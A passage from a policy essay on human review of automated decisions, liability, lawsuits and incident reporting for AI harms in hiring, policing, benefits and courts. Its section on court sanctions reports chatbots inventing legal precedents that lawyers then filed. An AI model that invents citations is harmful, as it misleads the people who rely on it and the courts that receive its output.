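| Connecticut | Starts in October 2027 | No audit, but testing can count as evidence |
| European Union | Main duties postponed to December 2027 | Developers assess their own hiring systems |

Illinois also requires employers to tell people when they use AI, but the state has postponed the rules on how to tell them, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Connecticut's law will make employers disclose a tool's name, its purpose and the personal data it analyses. Legislators dropped a requirement in earlier versions of the bill that employers give the main reasons for a rejection.

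Colorado retreated in a similar way. Its 2024 law would have required deployers to assess the effects of high-risk systems, including those used in hiring. The state postponed the law, then replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. The new version relies mainly on notices, explanations and human review.

California's civil rights rules make employers keep the data from automated decisions for four years, which should help applicants who sue. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) reports that state regulators have been increasing their scrutiny of hiring tools. According to Mills, a separate bill that would stop employers from using AI alone to fire or discipline workers was awaiting the governor's signature in late September.

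The EU's AI Act treats hiring systems as high-risk. Developers will have to check their training data for bias and document how the system works, and employers will have to assign people to oversee it. But developers can generally certify their own compliance, so the Act relies mostly on internal audits, though regulators can demand the documents later.

Notices are cheaper than audits, and they would help with one of New York's problems, since applicants can't complain about a tool they have never heard of. But a rejected applicant who knows the tool's name still can't tell whether it rejected people like them more often than others, because working that out requires the records of all the applicants.

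## Experiments on human review

After an automated system harms people, its deployer often promises that a person will check each output from then on. Australia's employment department promised more human decision-making when it resumed cancelling payments. In one survey, 80% of organizations with AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025).

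The value of a promise of human review depends on how many errors the reviewers catch. Suppose a system gets 5% of 10,000 cases wrong. If reviewers catch 30% of those 500 errors, 350 remain, as many as a system with a 3.5% error rate would make without review. Reviewers can also overturn correct outputs.

| Share of the 500 errors caught | Share of the 9,500 correct outputs overturned | Errors after review |
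|---:|---:|---:|
| 30% | 0% | 350 |
| 30% | 1% | 445 |
| 30% | 2% | 540 |
| 60% | 2% | 390 |

If both kinds of error are equally serious, reviewers who catch 30% of the wrong outputs do more harm than good once they overturn about 1.6% of the correct ones. A deployer therefore needs to know both rates, which are easiest to measure in experiments because the researchers know which outputs are wrong.

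### Face matching and mammograms

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, gave 376 paid volunteers 12 difficult pairs of photos and asked whether each pair showed the same person. One group saw only the photos. The others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which supposedly came from a computer or another human. For each pair, half of these volunteers saw one label and the rest saw the opposite label.

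When the photos showed two different people, volunteers without a label wrongly called them a match 19% of the time, compared with 25% for those who had read "same person" and 17% for those who had read "different people". The labels changed how much resemblance volunteers required before calling two faces a match, but did not make them measurably worse at telling faces apart, so telling reviewers to look harder might not help much.

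Labels presented as a human's had almost exactly the same effect as labels from a computer, although more volunteers said they distrusted human judgment. A second examiner who already knows the first one's verdict may therefore also be a weak check.

These volunteers still refused to confirm 75% of the false matches, which is much better than the 30% in the example above. But they also refused to confirm 28% of the true ones. If software produced 1,000 matches and 900 were right, reviewers like these would stop 75 of the 100 false matches and 252 of the 900 true ones. Police might accept that trade to avoid wrongful arrests. Real errors are probably harder to catch than these, because the software picks out lookalikes, which also weakens line-ups. Labels also seem to matter more when the faces are harder to see. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*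 (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) found that masks made people rely on the algorithm more.

Radiologists did much worse in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven of them graded 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The last column of the table applies the radiologists' results to the 500 errors in the example.

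| Radiologist's experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Errors left out of 500 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | 401 |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 376 |
| A lot | 82.3% | 45.5% | 273 |

The gap between the two middle columns somewhat overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because right suggestions probably helped the radiologists. The effect of experience is easier to trust because it agrees with other medical research. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarizes that research, which found that trainees and non-specialists accept wrong AI output more often, and that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. An agency that gives the checking to temporary staff, as HMRC did, should expect them to miss more errors.

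### Officials who follow advice selectively

Not every experiment finds automation bias. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc showed people in the Netherlands a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. This fits the face-matching result, where people deferred to both sources equally. The experiment shows that people do not favour algorithms over human experts, but not that they resist bad advice.

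In their second study, participants followed the advice more readily when it predicted poor performance by a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority. The version published in 2023 adds a third study, with Dutch civil servants, which found no such pattern. The researchers ran it soon after the childcare benefits scandal and suggest the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If they are right, a public failure can improve review in other agencies, though one study cannot show how long the effect lasts.

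Dutch police officers also followed advice selectively when researchers tested them with a mock system for predicting crime. According to *‘Just like I thought’*, they trusted recommendations that matched their professional judgment, and explanations made no difference. Such officers could correct errors that surprise them, but they would probably accept errors that match their prejudices.

### Bias that one case does not reveal

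In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people recruited online to choose three of five male candidates for interview. Two candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. These four were about equally qualified, and the fifth was plainly unsuitable. Participants had four minutes and had to favour one group because they could not split three places evenly between the two.

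For well-paid jobs, participants without AI advice chose mostly white candidates 49% of the time. This share rose to 90% when a simulated AI recommended only white candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-white candidates. When the simulated AI had a milder bias, copied from real language models, participants' choices shifted by almost exactly the size of that bias. Even among people who rated the advice as poor, the chance of preferring white candidates for well-paid jobs fell by about 45 percentage points when the AI recommended only non-white candidates.

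The participants were not professional recruiters. The candidates were about equally good, so following the advice never meant choosing a clearly worse one, and it was reasonable to use a recommendation to break a tie. Each person also saw only one example of each level of bias, too few to notice a pattern. A recruiter who handles hundreds of applications is more likely to notice one, but only by keeping count.

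Reviewers can miss a tool's bias because of how the job is designed as much as because of their own judgment. If a tool prefers one group among equally qualified applicants, each recommendation can look reasonable to someone who checks applicants one at a time. The bias appears only in the totals, which New York's impact ratios measure.

### Explanations

Developers often provide explanations of an AI's output to help reviewers catch its mistakes. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states, who used written case descriptions and chest X-rays to diagnose the causes of patients' acute respiratory failure.

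| Advice | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change with explanations |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary AI model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Systematically biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are measured from the 73.0% that clinicians achieved on their own. With the biased model, explanations made a difference small enough to be due to chance. Some of those explanations should have alerted clinicians to the bias. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that they showed the model was relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

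A hospital could miss this harm in its own results. If the advice were biased for a tenth of its patients and ordinary for the rest, with no explanations in either case, average accuracy would still rise by about 1.5 points, even though diagnoses for that tenth would get worse.

Other kinds of explanation may work better. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports a benefit in a parole experiment. However, the researchers simulated both the recommendations and the explanations, and they acknowledge that this limits how far the result generalizes.

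### Green's argument

If reviewers miss this much, a rule requiring them could do harm of its own. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policies from around the world and made that case. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The policies let agencies use risky algorithms on condition that a person can correct the output.
2. People cannot reliably tell which outputs need correcting.
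3. The condition therefore leaves much of the harm in place.
4. It nevertheless persuades officials, courts and the public that a flawed algorithm is safe to use.
5. It also shifts blame to the reviewer, who had little say over the algorithm's design or the decision to adopt it.

Most of the evidence concerns the second premise. Green cites automation bias and the decisions of American judges, who often reject a risk score's advice to release a defendant and are often harsher on Black defendants than on white ones with the same score. Judges have full authority to override the score, so authority alone does not make overrides accurate. Agencies also tend to adopt algorithms because the algorithms predict better than staff do, and then ask the same staff to find the algorithms' mistakes.

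Green's example for the fourth premise is a 2016 Wisconsin case in which the state's supreme court let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. There is no reason to consult the score unless it can change a sentence, and if it can, the judge's discretion has to remove the score's errors. The evidence that it does is poor. A newer example is HMRC's defence of its child benefit scheme, which was that staff decided each suspension.

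Detroit's police chief shifted blame after the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams. He said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed" and blamed a horrible investigation. He was right that the investigation was horrible, but his department had also chosen the software and at first let officers use it without a policy.

Green would keep the reviewers but require an agency to first justify using the algorithm at all, then show by experiment that its staff can oversee it, and get public approval before using it.

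### Replies to Green

The second premise is too strong if it means that review never works. Green mentions an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of a screening tool's errors. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, includes a finding that some judges outperform the algorithm's recommendations. In Michigan, unemployment fraud findings were wrong about half as often when an employee had taken part. Those may have been easier cases, but the result is still not a reason to remove employees from the process.

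None of these experiments tests the fourth premise, which is a claim about politics. Michigan's agency let its software make fraud findings with no employee involved, so it did not need a promise of review to adopt a flawed system. Review rules may matter more now that officials know about such scandals and want reassurance before they approve the next system.

Green's practical conclusion holds despite both replies. Catch rates vary so much between experiments that an agency cannot assume its own reviewers will do well, so it should measure how often they catch errors before counting them as a safeguard.

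### Conditions that help

Reviewers do better when they form a judgment before they see the system's. Green cites experiments in which people worked better with the algorithm after making a preliminary decision. Howard and colleagues describe a stricter version for forensic work, in which examiners decide without knowing the algorithm's result and a third party combines the two. This addresses the shift they found in their volunteers, but it also removes much of the labour saving, which is often why the deployer bought the system.

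Reviewers also need something to check the output against. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built a tool for Los Angeles court staff, who decide whether a debt collector's paperwork is good enough to win a case the debtor never contested. The tool uses language models to check each legal requirement and quotes the relevant passage from the case files. In a test with 66 law students, those who used the tool were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster than those without it. Quotations let reviewers check the case itself instead of judging a model's explanation of its reasoning. The experiment compared the whole tool with no tool, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the quotations.

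*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* found that people matching faces relied more on automation when they were under time pressure. Reviewers also need enough time to read a quotation for it to help them.

Reviewers have to be able to use their authority to reject a recommendation. If the allegations against UnitedHealth are true, its staff could in principle depart from the predicted length of a nursing home stay but risked their jobs by doing so. Milder rules can have a similar effect. Some agencies require a written reason and a supervisor's approval for every override, which may prevent careless overrides but also makes agreeing the easiest way to finish a case. Requiring a written reason for agreeing as well would remove part of the difference in effort.

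Feedback has the weakest evidence here, since none of the main experiments above tested it, but there is a good argument for it. Benefits officers otherwise learn how only some of their decisions turned out, so many of their mistakes stay hidden. The deployer could mix cases with known errors into the officers' normal work and tell them afterwards which ones they missed. If a team caught 30% of 200 such cases, the deployer would know the team's catch rate to within about six percentage points.

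Counting how often people override a tool doesn't show whether human review improves decisions. *Man and machine* covers a field experiment in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time. That figure doesn't show how often they would have made the same decision without the tool, or whether they were right in the other 30% of cases.

Even good reviewers correct only the case they are reviewing. The 150 errors caught in the opening example can help prevent later ones if someone records them, looks for a common cause and has the power to change the system. Otherwise, reviewers fix the same problem every day, like the nurses in Tucker and Edmondson's study.

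### Daily work under quotas

Most research on human oversight is either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Errors are usually common in these tasks. The radiologists, for example, saw a wrong suggestion in 12 of their last 40 mammograms. A reviewer who checks 50 cases a day from a system with a 0.1% error rate would see an average of one error every 20 working days, and might stop expecting any.

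Experiments are also short. Staff who use a system for a year could learn where it fails or become complacent because it is usually right. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends ways to design experiments that would measure such changes.

Laboratory results may exaggerate how much people in some jobs defer to AI. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a real-world trial in which researchers could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had received a medical chatbot's assessments from the notes of doctors who had not. This is evidence that the doctors did not copy the assessments wholesale, but it does not show that they would have caught a serious mistake.

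Quotas probably push reviewers to agree with the system. A volunteer in an experiment loses nothing by disagreeing, but a caseworker who disagrees may have to find documents, call the claimant and explain the delay to a manager. Staff at the Los Angeles court, for example, spend an average of four minutes on a case and have to verify more than a dozen requirements in that time. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases that the court had approved and found that 4% should have failed outright and another 10% contained inconsistencies that should have reduced the award.

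The research assistants who did that audit took about 14 minutes a case. The court handles up to 30,000 such requests a year. Reviewing them all would take up to 2,000 hours at four minutes each, or about 7,000 hours at 14 minutes each. The law students in the experiment also had more time than court staff get, so their results do not show how well the tool would work at four minutes a case.

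## Lawsuits, settlements and fines

The Los Angeles court would have to pay for thousands of extra hours of work a year to check its debt cases thoroughly, while debtors would get most of the benefit. Deployers face the same choice when a safeguard costs them money but protects other people. Lawsuits and fines can change that choice by making the deployer pay for the harm, but only if the deployer is likely enough to have to pay and the cost affects the people who choose whether to add the safeguard.

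### When a precaution pays for itself

In the standard theory, the prospect of paying damages after an injury leads organizations to take more care beforehand. Schlanger (2008), in *Operationalizing Deterrence*, calls this the foundational insight of research on the subject. In its simplest form, a deployer takes a precaution when it costs less than

s × q × H

H is the harm the precaution would prevent, q is the chance that someone discovers the harm, proves it and gets paid for it, and s is the share of the payment that the unit making the decision bears.

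Suppose a benefits agency could prevent $1 million in harm by spending $200,000 on extra checks. Claimants have a 30% chance of getting compensation, and the unit that runs the system would pay half of it. The unit's expected cost is 0.5 × 0.3 × $1 million, or $150,000, so it saves $50,000 on average by skipping the checks. Legal reforms can change that result.

| Reform | What changes | Unit's expected cost | Does the precaution pay? |
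|---|---|---:|---|
| None | – | $150,000 | No |
| Courts order deployers to disclose their records | q rises to 0.5 | $250,000 | Yes |
| The unit pays all compensation from its own budget | s rises to 1 | $300,000 | Yes |
| Courts award double damages | The payment for H doubles | $300,000 | Yes |
| Legislators cap damages at half the harm | The payment for H halves | $75,000 | No |
| Officials gain immunity from most lawsuits | q falls to 0.1 | $50,000 | No |

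The formula leaves out bad publicity, which some officials fear more than a payment. It also assumes that managers know roughly what the three numbers are and will still be in their jobs when the payment is due. If a lawsuit takes four years and managers move on after three, the manager who skipped the precaution may never have to budget for the payment, even if the agency pays in full.

### Who pays when people sue the police

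The best evidence on how much of a payout the responsible individual pays comes from American police forces. For *Police Indemnification* (2014), the legal scholar Joanna Schwartz collected records from 81 of them and found that officers paid about 0.02% of the more than $735 million plaintiffs recovered over six years, or about $147,000 between all of them. Governments paid the rest. An individual officer deciding whether to check an alibi would therefore pay practically none of any resulting payout.

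*How Governments Pay* (Schwartz, 2016) examined the budgets of 100 cities, counties and states to see whether lawsuits against the police cost police departments money. Of the 62 largest police agencies, 26 contributed nothing to settlements and judgments. The other 36 contributed in some way, but for at least 11 of them this had no financial effect. For example, a city might give its police $5 million a year for lawsuits, take back whatever they don't spend and cover anything above that amount. The police then appear to pay for their own lawsuits, but if they take a precaution that reduces settlements by $1 million, they keep none of the money. Together with the 26 that contributed nothing, at least 37 of the 62 agencies (60%) had no financial stake in being sued less. National governments can shield their agencies in the same way, and Australia's Robodebt settlements also came from public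 money.

A higher s may not change behaviour much. Schwartz spoke to officials from five agencies that paid for lawsuits out of their own budgets and felt the cost. Two said this led them to reduce risk. The other three said they would train and supervise officers just as carefully without that pressure, though police officials could be expected to say so. Some agencies that felt the cost had also been under federal investigation for systemic misconduct, so making a department pay is not enough by itself to prevent it.

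*The Heat is On* gives more direct evidence that lawsuits change what officers do. The study matched civil lawsuits against North Carolina police departments with records of traffic stops, and found that monthly stops fell by 16% after new litigation. Part of the drop could be regression to the mean, if people tend to sue after a period of unusually heavy enforcement. The reduction also seemed to benefit white motorists, while stops of Black motorists hardly changed. A department can evidently respond to lawsuits by making fewer stops without correcting how it makes them.

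### Departments that ignore their lawsuits

A lawsuit also produces information, which could help a deployer even if somebody else pays the settlement. The complaint describes what went wrong, and lawyers then question witnesses and obtain documents that managers may never have seen. But *Myths and Mechanics of Deterrence* (2010), Schwartz's study of 26 police agencies, found that officials rarely had much useful information about the lawsuits against them. Some departments ignored it intentionally. In others, computer problems, staff errors and deliberate sabotage undermined attempts to collect it.

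When someone sues a typical police department, the city's lawyers defend the case, the city pays, and the police keep no record of the allegations or the evidence. Such a department could lose ten lawsuits over the same photo line-up procedure without anyone noticing the pattern. Robert Williams's complaint against Detroit, for example, described much of what later went wrong in Porcha Woodruff's arrest.

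*What Police Learn from Lawsuits* (Schwartz, 2012) examines five departments that did better, in Los Angeles County, Seattle, Portland, Denver and Chicago. They investigated new allegations, looked for trends and compared closed court files with their own internal investigations. Some lawsuits alerted them to misconduct that nobody had reported through the complaints system. Court cases also often produced fuller evidence than their own investigators had found. Schwartz acknowledges that these departments still had high-profile incidents, and the study was not designed to measure whether misconduct fell.

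Hospitals are more likely than police departments to study their lawsuits. Schwartz (2015), in *Introspection Through Litigation*, found that most hospitals make some effort to do this, and attributes the difference to their incentives, their staff and their view of lawsuits as a useful source of information. Police departments mostly lack all three. An AI deployer could copy the hospitals fairly cheaply by having someone check, for each new complaint, whether the same system has treated other people the same way. This check matters more for software than for a single careless officer because a software fault usually affects more than one person.

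Lawsuits are a poor guide to how common a harm is, because few injured people sue. The size of a payment depends more on the injury than on how badly the defendant behaved.

### The detective in Florence, Kentucky

American police officers can often avoid liability through qualified immunity, which protects officials unless they violated clearly established law. A person can therefore prove that an arrest was wrongful and still get nothing. This makes Alain Vizcay Osorio's lawsuit over his 2024 arrest an important test of liability for arrests involving facial recognition.

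On 6 November 2026, federal judge Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the lawsuit. According to ID Tech, he wrote that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", and denied the detective immunity at this stage. He also saw good reason to believe that no warrant would have been issued if the detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the court has not yet decided what happened.

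The ruling should raise q a little, because lawyers elsewhere can cite it. But it does not bind other courts, and an appeals court could reverse it. The ruling will probably have even less effect on s for the detective, since Schwartz's figures suggest that his employer would pay any damages.

In January 2025, The Washington Post had already reported four cases in which Florence police arrested someone after a facial recognition match without independent corroboration. One of the four had pleaded guilty to theft, so an uncorroborated match can be correct. The other three cases were still pending, and Osorio's may have been one of them, since prosecutors dropped his charges later that year. The local prosecutor told the Post that he trusted officers to use common sense.

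The article appeared after Osorio's arrest, so the department could not have known about it at the time. But lawsuits in Detroit and New Jersey had already been public for years, and under Florence's own policy a match was reportedly only a lead. Under the model policy published by Kentucky's Justice and Public Safety Cabinet, a match likewise does not establish probable cause for an arrest. The department seems to have had the right rule but no effective way to make officers follow it.

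### Suing Workday instead of the employers

When hundreds of employers use the same hiring software, suing them one at a time may never make it worthwhile to fix the software. Suppose a developer has 1,000 customers, and a flaw in its product does $10,000 worth of harm to each customer's applicants. If correcting the flaw costs $200,000, no single employer would save money by doing it, even if it were certain to bear the full cost of the harm to its own applicants. The total harm is $10 million, so the developer would recover the cost of the correction if it expected to bear only 2% of that harm (s × q = 0.02).

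*Mobley v. Workday* could make a developer liable for that total. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's screening platform. Every employer rejected him, often within minutes. In 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers (Chang, 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*).

American discrimination law covers employers, employment agencies and any "agent" of an employer. Judge Rita Lin decided that Workday was not an employment agency because nothing showed that it recruited candidates, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). But she found it plausible that Workday was an agent, because employers had delegated to it the traditional job of rejecting and advancing applicants. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and let those alleging that the software disadvantaged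 protected groups proceed.

An agent normally acts under the control of the person who appointed it, but an employer cannot inspect Workday's algorithm or supervise it as it runs. A developer could therefore argue that it is an independent contractor and that the law doesn't cover it. Chang replies that the law requires only a right to control the agent, which an employer can have without using it. Employers can override individual rejections, audit the results, switch features off or end the contract. If courts accepted the developer's argument, a company could reduce its liability by making its software harder to understand.

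Chang would still exempt companies that only supply a tool, such as a database that doesn't score anyone. This limit is sensible, but it could encourage developers to change how they present their results without changing the results. For example, a developer could replace rejections with a ranked list that puts the same applicants on page 40, which can exclude them just as effectively.

In May 2025 the judge let other applicants over 40 join the age claim. Workday had disclosed processing about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period, so the group could become the largest of its kind. Workday argues that the age discrimination law does not allow job applicants to bring this type of claim. If an appeals court agrees, most of the potential liability disappears.

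The judge issued another decision in June 2026, though Duane Morris stresses that it was not a final ruling on the merits. According to FMG Law, the decision let Mobley's side pursue the theory that the software uses gaps in employment as a proxy for disability. It may also subject a developer based in California to that state's discrimination law when its customers hire in other places. ASE, an employers' association, considers this interpretation strained and says the appeals court could overturn it.

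More than three years after Mobley sued, no court has decided whether Workday's software discriminates. The case may already have influenced employers, because the court ordered Workday to hand over its customer list. SGR Law's *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire* warns of claims against those customers and disputes over who must reimburse whom. The outcome of those disputes matters for deterrence, because if contracts let a developer make its customers cover its losses, the cost falls on the organizations least able to correct the software.

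### Fines for invented citations

Court sanctions for AI-invented citations are a useful test of whether small, visible penalties stop people from repeating a harm. In these cases, a lawyer asks a chatbot for legal precedents, it invents some, and the lawyer files them without checking. The other side can discover the error by looking up the case, and the judge can fine the lawyer personally. The error is therefore much more likely to be discovered, and the person responsible much more likely to be penalized, than with most AI harms. Checking the citations takes only minutes.

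In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca*, the first widely reported case of lawyers citing decisions invented by a chatbot. A fine that size may be too small to make a lawyer who trusts the chatbot check its citations. Checking 20 citations at two minutes each takes 40 minutes, which costs $200 at $300 an hour. If the fine were the only consequence, checking would be worth $200 only to a lawyer who saw at least a 4% chance of getting caught with an invented case. Embarrassment and angry clients should lower that threshold considerably.

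Yet the cases multiplied, and by autumn 2025 a database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin contained about 500 from around the world. He was then finding two or three more a day. At that pace, the total would have passed 1,200 by December 2026. Many cases involve people without a lawyer, who may never have heard of *Mata*, but lawyers' share has grown. Business Insider reported in May 2025 that lawyers were responsible for three of the ten cases from 2023 and at least 13 of the 23 from the previous month.

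Growth in the number of users cannot explain all of the increase in cases of lawyers citing court decisions invented by AI. In the American Bar Association's surveys, the share of lawyers using AI rose from 11% in 2023 to 30% in 2024. Even if every lawyer had started using it by 2025, the number of users would have grown about ninefold, while these cases went from three in a year to at least 13 in a month. But each user may also have relied on AI for many more filings, and opponents and judges had learned to look for invented decisions.

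In July 2025 an Alabama judge, Anna Manasco, concluded that fines and public embarrassment were not effective deterrents, because there were so many cases. She removed three lawyers from the case before her and referred them to the state bar. Her conclusion may be right, but the number of cases is weak evidence for it, because there might have been ten times as many without fines and nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings lawyers checked properly.

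A better test would compare lawyers whom judges fined with those who got only a warning for a similar error, and count how many in each group did it again. Courts could also check every citation automatically at filing and return any document that cites a nonexistent case. That would raise the chance of discovery to nearly 100% and stop most of the harm before the other side spent money responding.

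### Payments and structural remedies

Woodbridge, New Jersey, and Detroit each paid $300,000 in 2024 to settle with a different man whom its police had wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. Woodbridge admitted no wrongdoing, according to the Post. Only Detroit agreed to change how its officers use a match.

A structural remedy doesn't depend on s or q the way a payment does. In the opening example, a court could order the agency to carry out the $200,000 checks, and it would no longer matter that the unit saves money by skipping them. But the court has to choose the right precaution, while an agency facing a large enough bill could look for a cheaper one that works just as well. Someone also has to make sure the agency obeys the order.

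The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted an unusually strict settlement. From 2012 to 2020, it used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot suspected shoplifters. In December 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US trade regulator, alleged that the system had produced thousands of false matches and that staff had followed, searched or publicly accused customers as a result. In less than a week, the system generated more than 900 alerts for one person in over 130 stores from coast to coast. Anyone who had compared those alerts would have known that most were false, but according to the FTC, Rite Aid neither tested the system's accuracy nor tracked its errors.

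Rite Aid disputed the allegations but agreed not to use facial recognition for security for five years. It also had to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms built from them. If it used a similar system after that, it would have to test the system regularly, tell customers about it and shut it down if it could not control the risks. The order included no fine and no money for the customers whom staff had wrongly accused.

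The FTC also alleged that Rite Aid had violated a 2010 order on data security. The company had therefore been under a structural remedy the whole time it used facial recognition, and that had not made it careful with its suppliers. The ban had little chance to prevent a repeat at Rite Aid, which had stopped using the technology in 2020 and closed its last stores in October 2025. The ban would mainly be useful as a warning to other retailers, and finding out how many now test their systems and count false alerts would measure that effect.

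### What changes in Europe on 9 December

New EU product liability rules apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. They explicitly treat software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. A developer that still controls the product can also be liable for a defect that appears later, through an update or the system's own learning.

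The rules raise q mainly by making harm easier to prove. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume the product was defective if the developer refuses. The court can also presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the damage, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. Without these rules, a patient harmed by a sepsis tool would have to explain how the model works, even though the hospital itself can't see inside it.

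However, these rules do not cover most of the harms in benefits and hiring. The rules cover death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files. A parent who loses an allowance or an applicant who loses an interview has instead suffered a financial loss or discrimination. The rules are also aimed mainly at developers. A deployer is liable in the same way if it substantially modifies the system, but not if it uses an unmodified system badly.

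A second EU proposal, the AI liability directive, would have applied to deployers as well as developers. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to help people who claimed that either was at fault. Courts could have ordered a developer or deployer to disclose evidence about a high-risk system and, under certain conditions, presumed that the fault had led to the system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims against a careless deployer therefore still depend mostly on national law, and the same mistake can have very different legal consequences in two member states.

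### When insurers demand changes, or leave

Schwartz found that insurance can strengthen deterrence, even though a deployer may worry less about a bill that someone else will pay. Many small American towns buy cover for their police from an outside insurer or a pool run jointly with other towns. These insurers base prices partly on past claims, analyse data from many departments and offer training. They occasionally require a department to change its policies or remove particular staff as a condition of cover, and some police agencies that did not comply lost their insurance and closed.

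An insurer like that could help prevent one deployer from repeating another's harm, since it pays for the first harm and has a reason to warn its other customers. But some insurers are trying to avoid AI risks altogether. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. W. R. Berkley, a large insurer, drafted a much broader exclusion covering almost any use of AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several insurers, including W. R. Berkley and AIG, were asking regulators for permission to exclude such risks, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so.

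An exclusion raises s for a rich company, because nobody else will pay, but it may achieve very little with a small one. A business with $100,000 in assets cannot pay a $1 million judgment. If q is 0.3, it can expect to lose at most $30,000, so a $200,000 precaution makes no financial sense, and the victims go largely uncompensated. Exclusions also remove the insurer's reason to inspect the system. Insurance that depended on testing would be better for both deterrence and victims, provided insurers have enough data on AI failures to price it.

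### Does liability teach organizations to hide their errors?

People who work on patient safety have long objected that the threat of a lawsuit makes staff conceal mistakes. The formula supports their objection, since a deployer can cut its expected costs by reducing q instead of the harm. Suppose H is $1 million, s is 0.5 and q is 0.6, so the expected cost is $300,000. A $200,000 precaution that prevented the harm would save money. But if the deployer could lower q to 0.2 by spending $20,000 on keeping fewer records and settling in secret, its total cost would be $120,000. It would therefore hide the harm, and its managers would lose the information they needed to prevent the next one.

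There is evidence that legal risk can discourage organizations from disclosing problems. Some New York employers paid for bias audits of their hiring tools and then declined to publish the results. Schwartz accepts that the threat of litigation can discourage police from disclosing errors, and in her earlier research she found that data on lawsuits had been deliberately sabotaged.

But lawsuits also uncover what organizations hide, because a plaintiff's lawyer has a reason to look for evidence and the power to demand it. This can include errors that employees have concealed from their own managers as well as the public. Most hospitals study their lawsuits, even though they are the usual example of an industry where liability keeps people from discussing errors. Removing liability would not by itself make employees more open. The nurses in Tucker and Edmondson's study rarely reported missing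 linen, which carried no risk of a lawsuit.

The law can make concealment more expensive than prevention. If courts presume fault when a deployer's records are missing, keeping fewer records might raise q to 0.8. A deployer that tried to hide the harm would then expect to pay $420,000, so the $200,000 precaution would again be cheaper. Europe's new product rules work this way when a developer refuses to disclose evidence, but they do not apply to a benefits agency that never recorded how many eligible people it cut off.

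## Incident databases and reporting duties

A lawsuit can uncover an error that an organization has hidden, but it often takes years, and other organizations may never hear of it. McGregor designed the AI Incident Database to spread knowledge of AI failures faster. Companies had trouble imagining how their systems could fail, and the lists of past failures that a few individuals kept online were hard to search.

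Suppose a social network is about to add automatic translation. Its risk officer can search the database for "translate" and find that police arrested a user after software translated "good morning" as "attack them". Nobody can rule out such errors, but the company can label the text as a machine translation. McGregor also expected the database to help employees win arguments, because managers who have seen a list of earlier harms can't claim that nobody could have known.

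### Entries made from news reports

Anyone can submit a link to a published article through a form on the database's website. An editor then decides whether the article describes a new incident or belongs with an existing one. The early database, for example, grouped 18 articles on the Boeing 737 MAX crashes under one incident number. Each entry lists the developer, the deployer and the people harmed, where known. The editors do not investigate, so they usually know only what journalists found out.

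A few people, most of them current or former editors, have each submitted hundreds of articles. One told Richards, Benn and Zilka (*From Incidents to Insights*, 2025) that they stop looking for articles on an incident when new ones add nothing interesting or when they run out of time.

In 2020 a search of the AI Incident Database for "facial recognition" already returned 89 reports, yet 12 of the 15 known wrongful arrests involving the technology in the United States happened after that. Nobody knows how many police forces consulted the database or how many arrests it prevented, so these figures don't prove it useless. But McGregor intended it for product managers, risk officers, engineers and researchers, so the Fargo detectives who pursued Angela Lipps had little reason to think of searching it.

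A deployer that does look may struggle to find failures with a particular cause. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the database offers several classification schemes, some based on harm and others on cause, but nobody has applied any of them to every incident. A benefits agency that wanted to know what happens when managers drop a safeguard would have to read many entries.

### What companies disclose afterwards

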